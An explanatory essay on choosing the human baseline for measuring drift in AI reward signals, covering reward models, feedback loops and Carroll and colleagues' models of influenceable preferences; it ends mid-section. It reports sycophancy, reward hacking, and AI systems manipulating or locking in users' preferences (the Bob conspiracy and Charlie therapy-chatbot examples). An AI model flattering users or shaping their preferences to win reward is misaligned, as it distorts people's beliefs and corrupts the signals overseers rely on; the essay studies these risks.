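# Choosing the human baseline when measuring drift of AI reward signals

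## Reward signals, drift and the need for a human baseline

A reward signal is the score that an AI system learns to raise during training. Almost anyone can say which of two answers is better, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use a score that stands in for human judgment. Training passes on to the AI system any errors in how the score represents people.

Reward drift is a change over time in how well a reward signal matches a stated human baseline, which is the set of human judgments chosen for comparison. The date of those judgments matters because human judgments also change. They may change partly because people use AI systems whose training relied on earlier human judgments. Two competent auditors can therefore disagree about whether the same reward signal has drifted if one compares it with judgments from 2022 and the other with judgments from this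 year.

### From human choices to a score

Suppose a user tells an assistant that he plans to ask his doctor for antibiotics to cure a cold. One answer opens with "No" and explains that viruses cause colds and antibiotics do not act on viruses. Another contains the same facts but starts with sympathy and gives the correction in its fourth sentence. A labeler, a worker paid to compare outputs, picks the better one.

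*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this kind of comparison to simulated robots and video games. Labelers watched two clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to choose between them. In some domains, people found this easier than giving absolute scores. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply at that pace, so the researchers trained a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgments to predict which outputs people would prefer.

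A reward model assigns each answer a number r. The difference between two numbers gives the predicted chance that a person picks answer A over answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess players' Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate the probability that one player beats the other. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

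Those choices do not fix a zero point for the scores. Adding five to every score leaves each prediction unchanged, which is why, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A rise in the average score from 2.1 to 3.4 between two versions of a reward model therefore does not show drift by itself. To measure drift, the auditor has to look at which of two answers each version scores higher.

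Developers then use the reward model to train the assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers fitted a reward model to rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. The assistant wrote answers to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limited how far training could move the assistant from its starting point in pursuit of a high score. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons of the new assistant's answers, fitting a new reward model and training again. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure captures the judgments of "a specific group of people", mostly their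 own labelers and researchers.

Later rounds need not involve the same amount of human work. Human feedback is still central to training, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), but developers now add synthetic data that models generate from written specifications. Anthropic says its assistant Claude ranks possible responses, and these rankings can train later versions of Claude.

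*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) goes further in its recipe for a family of reward models. In the first stage, people labeled a small set of comparisons, and language models labeled a larger one using the human examples as a guide. The second stage used no human annotation, and the final training set contained 26 million pairs. Even the human labels had some AI input, because annotators could consult AI assistants as long as they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues still class these labels as human annotation. An auditor who inherits a dataset of "human judgments" should therefore find out what AI help the labelers had.

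### The agreement score and what can move it

The agreement score is the share of test items on which the reward signal gives the higher score to the baseline's preferred option. If it does so in eight of ten comparisons like the one about antibiotics, the agreement score is 80%.

Random guessing between two responses would match a person's choice about 50% of the time, and a reward model can rarely reach 100% because people disagree with one another. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models matched 72.4% of the choices of labelers whose judgments they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labelers, which is respectable compared with the labelers' own rate of agreement.

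People also disagree with themselves, so a human baseline is noisy even without drift. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs within and across sessions over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some recorded answers express no preference, because people asked for a rating will give one even if they have no view. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

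The size of the test also matters. With ten items, a score of 80% has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points, so a fall to 60% could easily be luck. With a thousand items, the standard error is a little over one point. If agreement on a test of that size falls from 80% in 2022 to 60% in 2026, the fall can have three sources.

The reward signal may have changed. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, that is, more inclined to please users than to correct them, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This explanation does not require people's views on flattery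 to have changed.

Or the judges may have changed, because a company hired different labelers or the same people came to want something else. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They found that voters rejected both answers more and more often even when the models had not changed, although the ranking of the models held steady in 2024. An agreement score depends only on which answer people prefer, so it would fall if their preferences changed but need not fall if they only became stricter.

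The test items may also have changed. Participants in the kidney study were less consistent when the two patients had more advantages to trade off against each other. A 2026 test with closer choices than the 2022 test will tend to show lower agreement even if nobody has changed their mind. New items can also expose errors the reward model already had. As an assistant trains against a reward model, it may learn to produce answers that score well without being good, and a test drawn from its latest answers will contain more of them. *Controllable AI* (2026) names going stale and being exploited as two ways a learned reward can fail. A reward model can go stale even if it stays the same, because people's preferences can change.

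An auditor can separate the sources by changing one thing at a time. To isolate the reward signal, the auditor scores the 2022 items with the 2026 reward signal and compares the results with the 2022 labels. To isolate the judges, the auditor asks 2026 judges about the 2022 items and compares their choices with the 2022 reward signal. Test items are harder to isolate because no one can go back and ask the 2022 judges about 2026 items. The closest substitute is to give both sets of items to the 2026 judges and the 2026 reward signal, and check whether they agree less on the newer set.

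### The feedback loop

The judges also use the system, though the discussion so far has treated them as independent of it. An assistant learns from human judgments and answers millions of questions, and some of its users adopt its opinions or get used to its manners. The same users, or people like them, then supply the ratings and comparisons that train the next reward model and that auditors use to check it. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that developers mistakenly treat preference data as independent of the model, and users mistakenly treat the model as an outside party, so the same opinion gets counted twice.

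Qiu and colleagues model the loop mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes their own noisy observations and listens to the AI, which pools what people believe. The AI gives weight λ₁ to each person's view, and each person gives weight λ₂ to the AI's. When (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group settles on a false estimate and grows confident in it. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The people in this model never talk to each other and never learn to discount the AI. The result therefore shows that modest trust could be enough for the loop to mislead a population, but data are needed to tell whether it has.

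The effect on measurement is easy to produce on a small scale. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 annotators tag quotes from community conversations by theme. Measured against the majority tags of unaided annotators, GPT-4's tags scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions before deciding, and when their majority tags became the answer key, the same GPT-4 output scored 0.79 because the annotators had moved towards it. These were crowdworkers on an ambiguous task, and experts might resist the suggestions better. But the experiment had a control group, whereas a population that has lived with AI assistants for years has no obvious untouched group to compare it with.

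The antibiotics example, in which an assistant must decide how bluntly to tell a user that he is wrong, shows how this affects a measurement of drift. Suppose that in 2022 labelers preferred the blunt answer in seven of ten comparisons, and that the reward signal then in use matched their choices in eight. Over the next four years people get used to assistants that soften every correction. A 2026 panel sees the same ten comparisons and prefers the blunt answer in only four, having switched to the gentler one in three cases. Meanwhile the developer has retrained the reward signal on current feedback, and it now matches the 2026 panel in nine comparisons. Its one miss is in a comparison where the judges' preference did not change, so it matches only six of the 2022 labels. Measured against the judges of each year, agreement has risen from 80% to 90%, but measured against the 2022 labels throughout,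 it has fallen from 80% to 60%.

The numbers are invented, but a pull towards gentle answers is plausible. People often say they want truthfulness from AI, yet *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cautions that this may not be what they prefer when they use it. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude users gave above-average approval to conversations with more potential to distort their beliefs, values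 or actions. These findings concern what people like at the time and don't show that years of use have changed their preferences.

### Candidate baselines

A historical snapshot is a baseline of human judgments recorded at a past date and kept unchanged, such as the 2022 labels above. If it is old enough, AI had little chance to shape it. However, a snapshot also becomes outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied strongly to people's historical preferences will become "progressively misaligned" as their surroundings change.

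A present-day panel collects fresh judgments from people living now, so it reflects changes in how people judge, including any that AI has caused.

The reflective baseline is the set of judgments people would hold if they had more information, time and discussion. Nobody can record it directly, so any usable version is an approximation.

The no-AI counterfactual is an estimate of what people today would judge had AI not influenced them. Its main use is to measure AI's effect on human judges, which is the difference between this estimate and the judgments of a present-day panel. Choosing among the baselines is partly a question of values. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of a woman who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order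 some.

An induced change is a change in human judgment caused by AI influence, whether good or bad. A legitimate change is one that a reward signal ought to follow, whatever its cause. Evidence could in principle settle whether a change was induced, but calling a change legitimate is a value judgment.

Reactions to blunt answers show that whether AI caused a change in people's judgment doesn't settle whether a reward signal should follow it. If years of flattery from AI have made people touchy about correction, there is a good case for not following that change. But if a soothing assistant let a user make an expensive mistake, and he now wants to hear "No" in the first sentence, AI caused that change too, and a reward signal should probably follow it. Judgments also change without AI. A public health campaign might give people the same taste for plain speech about antibiotics, and a labeler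 might pick the shorter answer because his shift is nearly over. Keswani and colleagues put this kind of fatigue among the changes that an AI system ought to ignore. An auditor who removed all of AI's influence and kept everything else would therefore discard what the user learned from his mistake and keep the effect of the labeler's fatigue.

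## What each baseline counts as drift

The four baselines differ in whose judgment counts and when, and the difference matters most if an AI system can change the judge. Carroll and colleagues model that situation mathematically. One can use their model to calculate what each judge would favor in the same case and what an AI trained to satisfy that judge would do.

### A judge who can change

The usual model of training by reward is the Markov decision process. It lists the situations the world can be in, the actions open to the AI, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

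M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

S is the set of situations, A is the set of actions the AI can take, and Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in. The reward function R_θ gives the value that a person in state of mind θ assigns to each possible step. T gives the probability of the next situation and state of mind, given the current ones and the AI's action, so an action can change the situation, the person's state of mind, or both.

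"State of mind" is broad here. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as what the best available reward-learning method would produce if run on that person now. Such methods pick up beliefs, moods and biases along with values. If a developer fits one reward model to someone's choices on Monday and another to their choices on Friday, the two models may differ because the person changed their values, learned a fact or was hungry on one of those days.

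The model also gives a precise meaning to AI influence. Let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. The natural reward evolution is then

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

which is the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind over H steps if the AI does nothing. An AI influences the person if its behavior changes these probabilities. Teaching and deceiving both count, as they do for induced change. The definition does need a meaning for "doing nothing", which is awkward for a news feed that has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive option and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

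They then compare eight objectives, five of which closely match the baselines. They wrote these as goals for an AI, whereas an auditor only needs a standard for measuring drift, but both uses require choosing whose judgment to use.

*Initial reward* evaluates every step using the person's starting state of mind, θ₀, as in a historical snapshot. *Real-time reward* and *final reward* both resemble a present-day panel. Under real-time reward, the person at each step evaluates that step, as when an auditor compares each year's reward signal with that year's judges. Under final reward, the person at the end evaluates everything that came before, as when today's panel judges both old and new outputs. *Natural shifts reward* uses the states of mind the person would have had without the AI, so it is a no-AI counterfactual. *Privileged reward* uses one state of mind, θ*, that somebody has chosen as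 correct. It matches the reflective baseline if θ* is the person's state of mind after good reflection.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing at each step. Showing him the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values a step without the content at 10 and a step with it at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he values a step without it at −100 and a step with it at 100.

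Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the AI optimizes real-time reward. Natural Bob gives the first conspiracy item −100 points, and influenced Bob gives every later one 100. Over n steps, constant conspiracy content therefore earns −100 + 100(n − 1), while doing nothing earns 10n. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but influencing Bob earns more over three (100 versus 30) and over any longer horizon.

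Final reward makes influence worthwhile even sooner. After a single conspiracy item, influenced Bob looks back and awards it 100, against the 10 that natural Bob would have given for inaction. The totals over ten steps show how much depends on the judge:

| Baseline | Objective | Never show conspiracy content | Always show it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Historical snapshot | Initial reward | 100 | −1,000 |
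| Present-day panel, each step judged at the time | Real-time reward | 100 | 800 |
| Present-day panel, everything judged at the end | Final reward | 100 | 1,000 |
| No-AI counterfactual | Natural shifts reward | 100 | −1,000 |
| Reflective baseline, if it sides with natural Bob | Privileged reward | 100 | −1,000 |
| Reflective baseline, if it sides with influenced Bob | Privileged reward | −1,000 | 1,000 |

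The same split appears in an audit. Suppose a developer trains a reward signal on natural Bob's judgments and, after months of conspiracy content, retrains it on influenced Bob's. The new signal scores conspiracy content higher, and agreement with a snapshot of natural Bob falls from 100% to zero. But each version agreed completely with Bob as he was when the developer trained it, so an auditor who uses a present-day panel finds no drift. That auditor would have found drift if the developer had kept the old signal. The new signal has also drifted relative to the no-AI counterfactual, because Bob would have stayed in his natural state if left alone. The reflective verdict depends on what Bob would think after checking the claims, which the model doesn't specify.

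The snapshot looks sensible here only because the developer recorded it early enough. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collected his judgments, initial reward favors showing him conspiracy content forever. The no-AI counterfactual does better in that case, because one step of inaction would return Bob to his natural state, and from then on his judgment in that state is the one that counts.

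Asking Bob does not help, because no policy is best by the values of both natural Bob and influenced Bob. Natural Bob wants no conspiracy content even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it even if he stopped being one.

The totals can't be used to choose between them either. Real-time reward adds natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's +100 as if both used the same units. A defender of that objective might reply that if natural Bob had minded very much, he would have set a penalty large enough to outweigh everything that followed. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the two could keep raising their numbers without end. Adding is plainly suspect in another of their examples, where a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in one state of mind, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in the other. The person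 prefers inaction in both states, yet the real-time total is higher for influence because both values are higher in the second state.

Learned rewards make such sums even harder to defend, because reward models fitted separately to the two Bobs have no common zero point. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who suggests weighting the values of past, present and future selves. That also needs a common scale, and someone has to choose the weights. An agreement score avoids the problem of units, but the auditor still has to decide which Bob's preferences to use.

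### The same numbers with a different story

Most readers will side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues test that reaction with a story that uses the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. Tired Diana values being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. A nudge energizes her. Energized Diana values being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired and would object.

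Diana's case is mathematically identical to Bob's. If an objective uses only the rewards and the rules of change and favors inaction for Bob, it must also favor inaction for Diana. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone will feel that Diana's energized self has the better claim to speak for her. If the two cases deserve different answers, no such objective can get both right.

One can object that the model leaves out what matters, such as the fact that the conspiracy claims are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends on an incomplete description, but reply that descriptions learned from human feedback will be incomplete in practice. This seems right for any dataset that records choices without reasons. One can also doubt the intuition about Diana, since a tired person may be entitled to some peace, and Carroll and colleagues themselves rate constant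 nudging as hard to assess. But their argument requires only that the two stories could call for different answers.

Real choices raise the same difficulty. In the kidney study, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate decision model to each participant's answers in each session. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others changed in ways that looked random. The choices alone do not show whether a participant used fewer features because they had worked out what mattered or because sixty comparisons per session had become tedious. Kanwal and Tran (2026) make the related point in *Constructive Alignment* that an AI system can satisfy expressed preferences equally well whether it respects people or has shaped them to want what it offers.

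The extra information could come from the standards of the AI's role, such as that of a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose using instead of preferences in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. These standards would give an auditor a reason to object to the treatment of Bob without choosing between his two selves. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate the standards, and AI can influence those people too. The auditor would still need to decide whose view of a good assistant counts, and from what date.

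### When the baseline becomes the target

Reporting a drift score in an audit does not change anyone's incentives, but once a developer retrains the reward signal to improve the score, the AI system learns to satisfy the chosen baseline, including its mistakes.

A snapshot risks what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which an AI keeps a person in a particular state of mind. If the developer recorded Bob's judgments when he was a conspiracy theorist and he later stops being one by chance, the best policy under initial reward is to influence him to become one again. In a less contrived example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot. The developer learns his preferences at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and trains the chatbot to score well by those preferences over long conversations. The chatbot may then encourage patterns that Charlie would otherwise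 have come to question. Fresh judgments do not necessarily fix this, because a locked-in person may sincerely ask for more of the same.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* puts numbers on a gentler version. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind model a person whose circumstances change steadily and an assistant that keeps a record of the person's values. Three quantities matter: α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards the record, λ is how fast the assistant updates the record, and w is how fast the person adapts to new circumstances. In the long run the person's values trail behind circumstances by

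(α + λ) / (λw)

steps. With the default settings of their simulations, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40 steps. Without the assistant's pull (α = 0) it would be 20. Updating the record five times as fast cuts the lag to 24 steps, and as λ approaches zero, which is the case of a snapshot nobody updates, the lag grows without limit.

The gap between the record and the person, by contrast, stays at 1/λ steps of change, or ten steps at the default setting, however strongly the assistant pulls. An auditor who compared only the assistant's record with the person's present values would find the same ten-step gap whether the person trailed by 20 steps or by 40. An AI's agreement with people today can therefore look stable while the AI slows the change in their values.

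The model contains no human data, and it assumes that each set of circumstances has a best set of values and that moving towards it is an improvement. A reader who rejects that assumption can still accept that the assistant slows people down without concluding that it harms them.

Derek's case is stranger, because serving his initial preferences changes them. Carroll and colleagues adapt it from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does not pursue it on his own. His AI assistant could motivate him, and under initial reward it should. Derek becomes a poet, but he hates the life and values each further step of it at −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because initial reward still uses the preferences he had before he became a poet.

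An AI that ignores later preferences can still alter them as a side effect. This happens with Derek because the outcome he wanted comes with a new state of mind. A perfect score against a snapshot is therefore no evidence that an AI has left its judges' preferences unchanged. The no-AI counterfactual does not help here either, since Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI. Real-time reward, which went wrong with Bob, gives the better answer here, which is to leave Derek alone. Final reward produces an odd plan in which the assistant encourages Derek until the last step and then stops, so that he is ambitious again when he judges the result.

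Much engineering work tries to deal with outdated preferences by following new ones. *Controllable AI* describes a method that gives old preference data exponentially less weight. It also notes that penalizing an AI for straying from its starting point does not fix an outdated reward. *PEARL* (2026) tests a learning method on simulated users, three quarters of whom reverse their preferences over the first three rounds and then keep the new ones. By the tenth round, the method's average reward is 3.6 points higher than that of a simpler method. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries as a stand-in for future changes in values, and estimates from each annotator's choices how much weight they give to different moral concerns. These are sensible tests of whether a system can keep up with changing preferences. In *PEARL*'s simulation,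 though, the reversed preferences are correct by construction, and a user whom the system had talked into them would look the same as one who changed their mind independently.

A developer who corrects a reward signal to match people today therefore risks rewarding the AI for influencing them. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average reward can be higher after influence than it could be without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximizes real-time reward will influence the person.

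Ordinary training on human feedback can be compared to final reward, because labelers judge an answer after reading it. They may prefer an answer because it is good, but also because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information. The comparison treats each fragment of text as a separate step and assumes that labelers are in the same state of mind before reading each answer. If a whole reply counts as a single step, the training looks more like an objective that considers only the next reward.

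Short-sightedness is only a partial protection. Clickbait brings an immediate reward and disappoints users later, so an AI that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Repeated retraining can also make a short-sighted system behave like a far-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of the system's own choices, and the predictions are good enough, the system moves towards the sequence of videos that keeps people watching longest.

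The no-AI counterfactual is a cautious target that allows for people's natural development, which Carroll and others have estimated in simulated recommender systems, but excludes any improvement that depends on the AI. A tutor trained this way would try to satisfy the judgments its student would have made without a tutor. Carroll and colleagues also consider forbidding influence outright, but in most of their examples that leaves inaction as the only permitted policy. Requiring every version of the person to prefer the outcome to inaction often has the same result.

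### Four kinds of change

Bob, Diana and Derek each have two states of mind, but a real population changes for several reasons at once. It helps to separate four of these reasons: people learn facts, their culture changes, they think harder about what they already know, or someone manipulates them.

Learning facts from AI is a hard case for the no-AI counterfactual, because this baseline removes what people learned along with any effect of the AI's flattery. Carroll and colleagues think a change in someone's beliefs generally should not count as a change in their reward function. An auditor can apply that idea by asking judges what they believe as well as what they prefer.

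A present-day panel that works quickly can give judgments that its own members would change by the next day. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) draws on psychology and behavioral economics to argue that judgments made in the moment differ systematically from those people make after reflecting, getting new information or living with the consequences. People who judge quickly rely on cues such as how fluent an answer sounds.

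Manipulation is the hardest test for the reflective baseline, since successful manipulation may survive reflection. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring how much a person, looking back from their final state of mind, would want things to have gone differently. After being influenced, Bob would have no complaints, so this measure cannot work alone. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other constraints, including limits on manipulation.

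Each row of the table below starts with a reason people's judgments have changed. In every row, a developer has updated the reward signal to match their new judgments. "Drift" means the updated signal has moved away from the baseline.

| Change in judgment | Historical snapshot | Present-day panel | No-AI counterfactual | Reflective baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning facts** | Drift. Errs by holding people to old mistakes. | No drift. Errs if the panel has not yet learned the facts. | Drift if people learned from AI, which is an error when the facts are true. Otherwise no drift. | No drift. Errs if the judges never receive the relevant facts. |
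| **Ordinary cultural change** | Drift. Errs when the new norm deserves to be followed. | No drift. Errs when the new norm is a shared prejudice. | No drift. Errs in the same way as the panel. | Drift only if people would reject the new norm on reflection. Errs if the judges merely repeat the views of their time. |
| **Reflection** | Drift. Errs by preferring first thoughts. | No drift if the panel has reflected too. Errs if it judges in haste. | Drift if AI helped people think, which is an error when they thought well. Otherwise no drift. | No drift. Errs if the procedure stops too early. |
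| **Manipulation** | Drift, correctly, if the record is older than the manipulation. Errs if it is not. | No drift. Errs by accepting the result. | Drift, correctly, if AI did the manipulating. Errs if people did it without AI. | Drift if reflection undoes the manipulation. Errs if people still endorse what someone manipulated them into. |

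## Measuring against a record of past human judgments

An auditor who measures against a historical snapshot counts any later change in human judgment as drift, even when people have only corrected a mistake. The snapshot is still worth keeping because AI systems built after the judgments were made cannot have influenced them. The auditor can also repeat the comparison exactly, so any difference from last year's result comes from the reward signal.

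A snapshot also reveals slow change. If a reward signal and the public both come to differ from their 2022 judgments on another 2% of test items each year, the signal differs from the snapshot on 10% of the items after five years. People are unlikely to notice how far their own taste has moved in that time.

People's memories are a poor substitute for a record. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that people who lived through a period look back on it knowing what came later. They cite Mastroianni and Gilbert, who found that people consistently believe others used to be kinder and more honest. Surveys repeated over the years, such as the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, contradict this, because people's ratings of the morality of their own day stay roughly level.

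### Building the snapshot

The auditor starts by choosing a date and naming the influences it predates. Judgments from the summer of 2022 predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, but they come after years of recommended videos and news feeds. An earlier date excludes more influences but leaves fewer usable items. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on nothing later than 1913 and could keep only 376 of the 805 prompts in a standard test for chat assistants.

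The date on a record can also be wrong. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books composed before 1840 and dated many of them by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. This led to errors such as confusing the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, with the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection effectively ended in 1644 but also contained twentieth-century material. Liu then re-dated the books and deleted passages containing later names. Searching for the same names could only confirm that the deletion had worked, so Liu looked for other signs of late text and found more, including at least four books that appear to date from after 1840. None of the tests on the finished model had revealed them. An auditor with a file of "2022 labels" should likewise check for later corrections and AI assistance using evidence that was not used to select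 the file.

The archive should hold the full items, the exact instructions given to labelers, and details of who the labelers were and what help they had. The instructions matter because a labeler told to put safety first will choose differently from one told to put helpfulness first. Individual choices are worth keeping alongside the majority verdict, as are repeated judgments of the same item by the same person, which show how much of any disagreement is noise.

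Part of the set should stay sealed from anyone who trains reward models. If agreement later rises on the open items but not on the sealed ones, the developer probably trained on the open items. The sealed part has to be set aside early. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models represent the years 1831 to 1930, using answers from 187 historical texts. They release only a sample of their questions, but they think it is too late to make a truly sealed test of this kind because the texts are already public. They found the risk from this small for obscure books. Four models tried to fill in missing names in 60 passages and got none right in 240 attempts.

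Each new version of the reward model then scores the same items. Because the items do not change, the auditor can look at just those on which the two versions differ. Suppose the old version matched 800 of 1,000 recorded choices and the new one matches 770, having lost 70 matches and gained 40. The standard error of the change is

√(70 + 40 − (70 − 40)² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.010

or about one percentage point, so a fall of three points is unlikely to be luck. If the auditor had used a different set of 1,000 items for each version, the standard error would have been about 1.8 points and the same fall would have been much less convincing.

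Some items will have to be dropped because their meaning has changed. Beriberi is caused by a vitamin deficiency, but encyclopedias of the early twentieth century often attributed it to a fungus. If a reward model prefers the modern explanation, its disagreement with a 1913 judge shows nothing about values. The auditor should choose which items to drop before seeing how the new reward model scores them, since it is tempting to find fault with items that give an unwelcome result. The report should give the number dropped and the most they could have changed the agreement rate. If the auditor drops 60 of 1,000 items and the reward model matches 752 of the remaining 940, agreement is 80%. With the 60 items restored, it would be between 75.2% and 81.2%.

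### What can serve as the record

Archived preference datasets, such as the InstructGPT rankings, are the most suitable records because they already contain pairs of answers and a person's choice between them. The InstructGPT rankings are limited as a baseline because they are recent and come from a small group of contractors, who judged answers to prompts that people were sending to a language model at the time.

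Long-running surveys cover far more people and go back further. The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since the early 1980s, before recommender systems or chatbots could have shaped the answers. But respondents reported attitudes rather than comparing two answers from an assistant, so the auditor has to turn those attitudes into comparisons. One way is to write pairs of answers that differ only in the attitude a survey question measures, then check whether the reward model prefers the answer that matches the attitude of most respondents. This step adds error, since someone who tells a pollster that obedience is important in children may still dislike an assistant that lectures parents about it. Surveys are therefore better for checking broad values than tone or helpfulness.

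Text written before chatbots, such as books, newspapers and letters, covers more subjects than any survey, but it seldom records what people would have chosen. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues add that the written record is a biased sample of past behavior.

Using a modern language model to turn old text into judgments is risky. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) compared language models' readings of climate descriptions in centuries-old documents with readings by experts. Without examples to guide them, models from six separately developed families erred in the same direction, giving warmer readings for more recent text. A constant error would have little effect on a comparison between dates, but one that grows with the date can be mistaken for a real trend. If an auditor used such a model to extract moral attitudes from old letters, a similar error could look like a change in values.

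Style causes a second problem, because a reward model's low score for a Victorian letter may reflect the letter's prose rather than its opinions. Luo and colleagues had a modern AI rewrite a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning in nineteenth-century prose, keeping the difficulty the same. A modern model's accuracy fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while their historical model's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

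### Language models trained only on old text

A language model trained on text from one period might answer questions that no surviving document covers. An auditor could show it two answers to a new prompt and ask which is better, or check which one it gives the higher probability. Asking a modern model to imitate the period works badly, though it would be the simplest approach.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. A second model, trained to date prose, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help, but further training on period text helped a good deal. A smaller version of GPT-4o trained this way fooled the dating model, though experts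 were harder to fool. Given one genuine passage and three by AI models, experts picked the genuine one 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They chose the retrained model's passage 30% of the time and the unmodified GPT-4o's 10%. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training a model on period text from the start.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, trained modern Llama 3 models further on historical text, which takes less compute than training from scratch. This produced 18 models covering the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Even the medieval models began as modern ones, and nothing in the procedure removes what they had already learned. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. The models are useful for testing whether an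 algorithm can follow changing values, but they are a poor record of what people valued in 1400.

TypewriterLM, built by Luo and colleagues, is a much stricter attempt. It has 7.24 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and was trained on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published between 1700 and 1913. To teach it to answer questions without introducing modern language, they built example answers from historical documents. Each answer could contain only words from its source passage and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

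They tested the cutoff on 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025, taken from Wikipedia timelines. One test measured how surprising the model found a description of each event:

surprise in bits per byte = −ln(probability of the description) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

A description has a low surprise score if the model predicts it well. For TypewriterLM and other historical models, surprise began to rise around their cutoff dates and stayed higher afterwards. For a modern Llama model, it stayed nearly flat. This is good evidence that the cutoffs had an effect, but an average over many events can hide a few leaks.

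The second test therefore asked the models to explain individual events and give the year. It used 1,744 events that a modern model could identify. The talkie model in the table is a larger historical model with a cutoff at the end of 1930 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). The figures for both models come from versions trained to answer questions.

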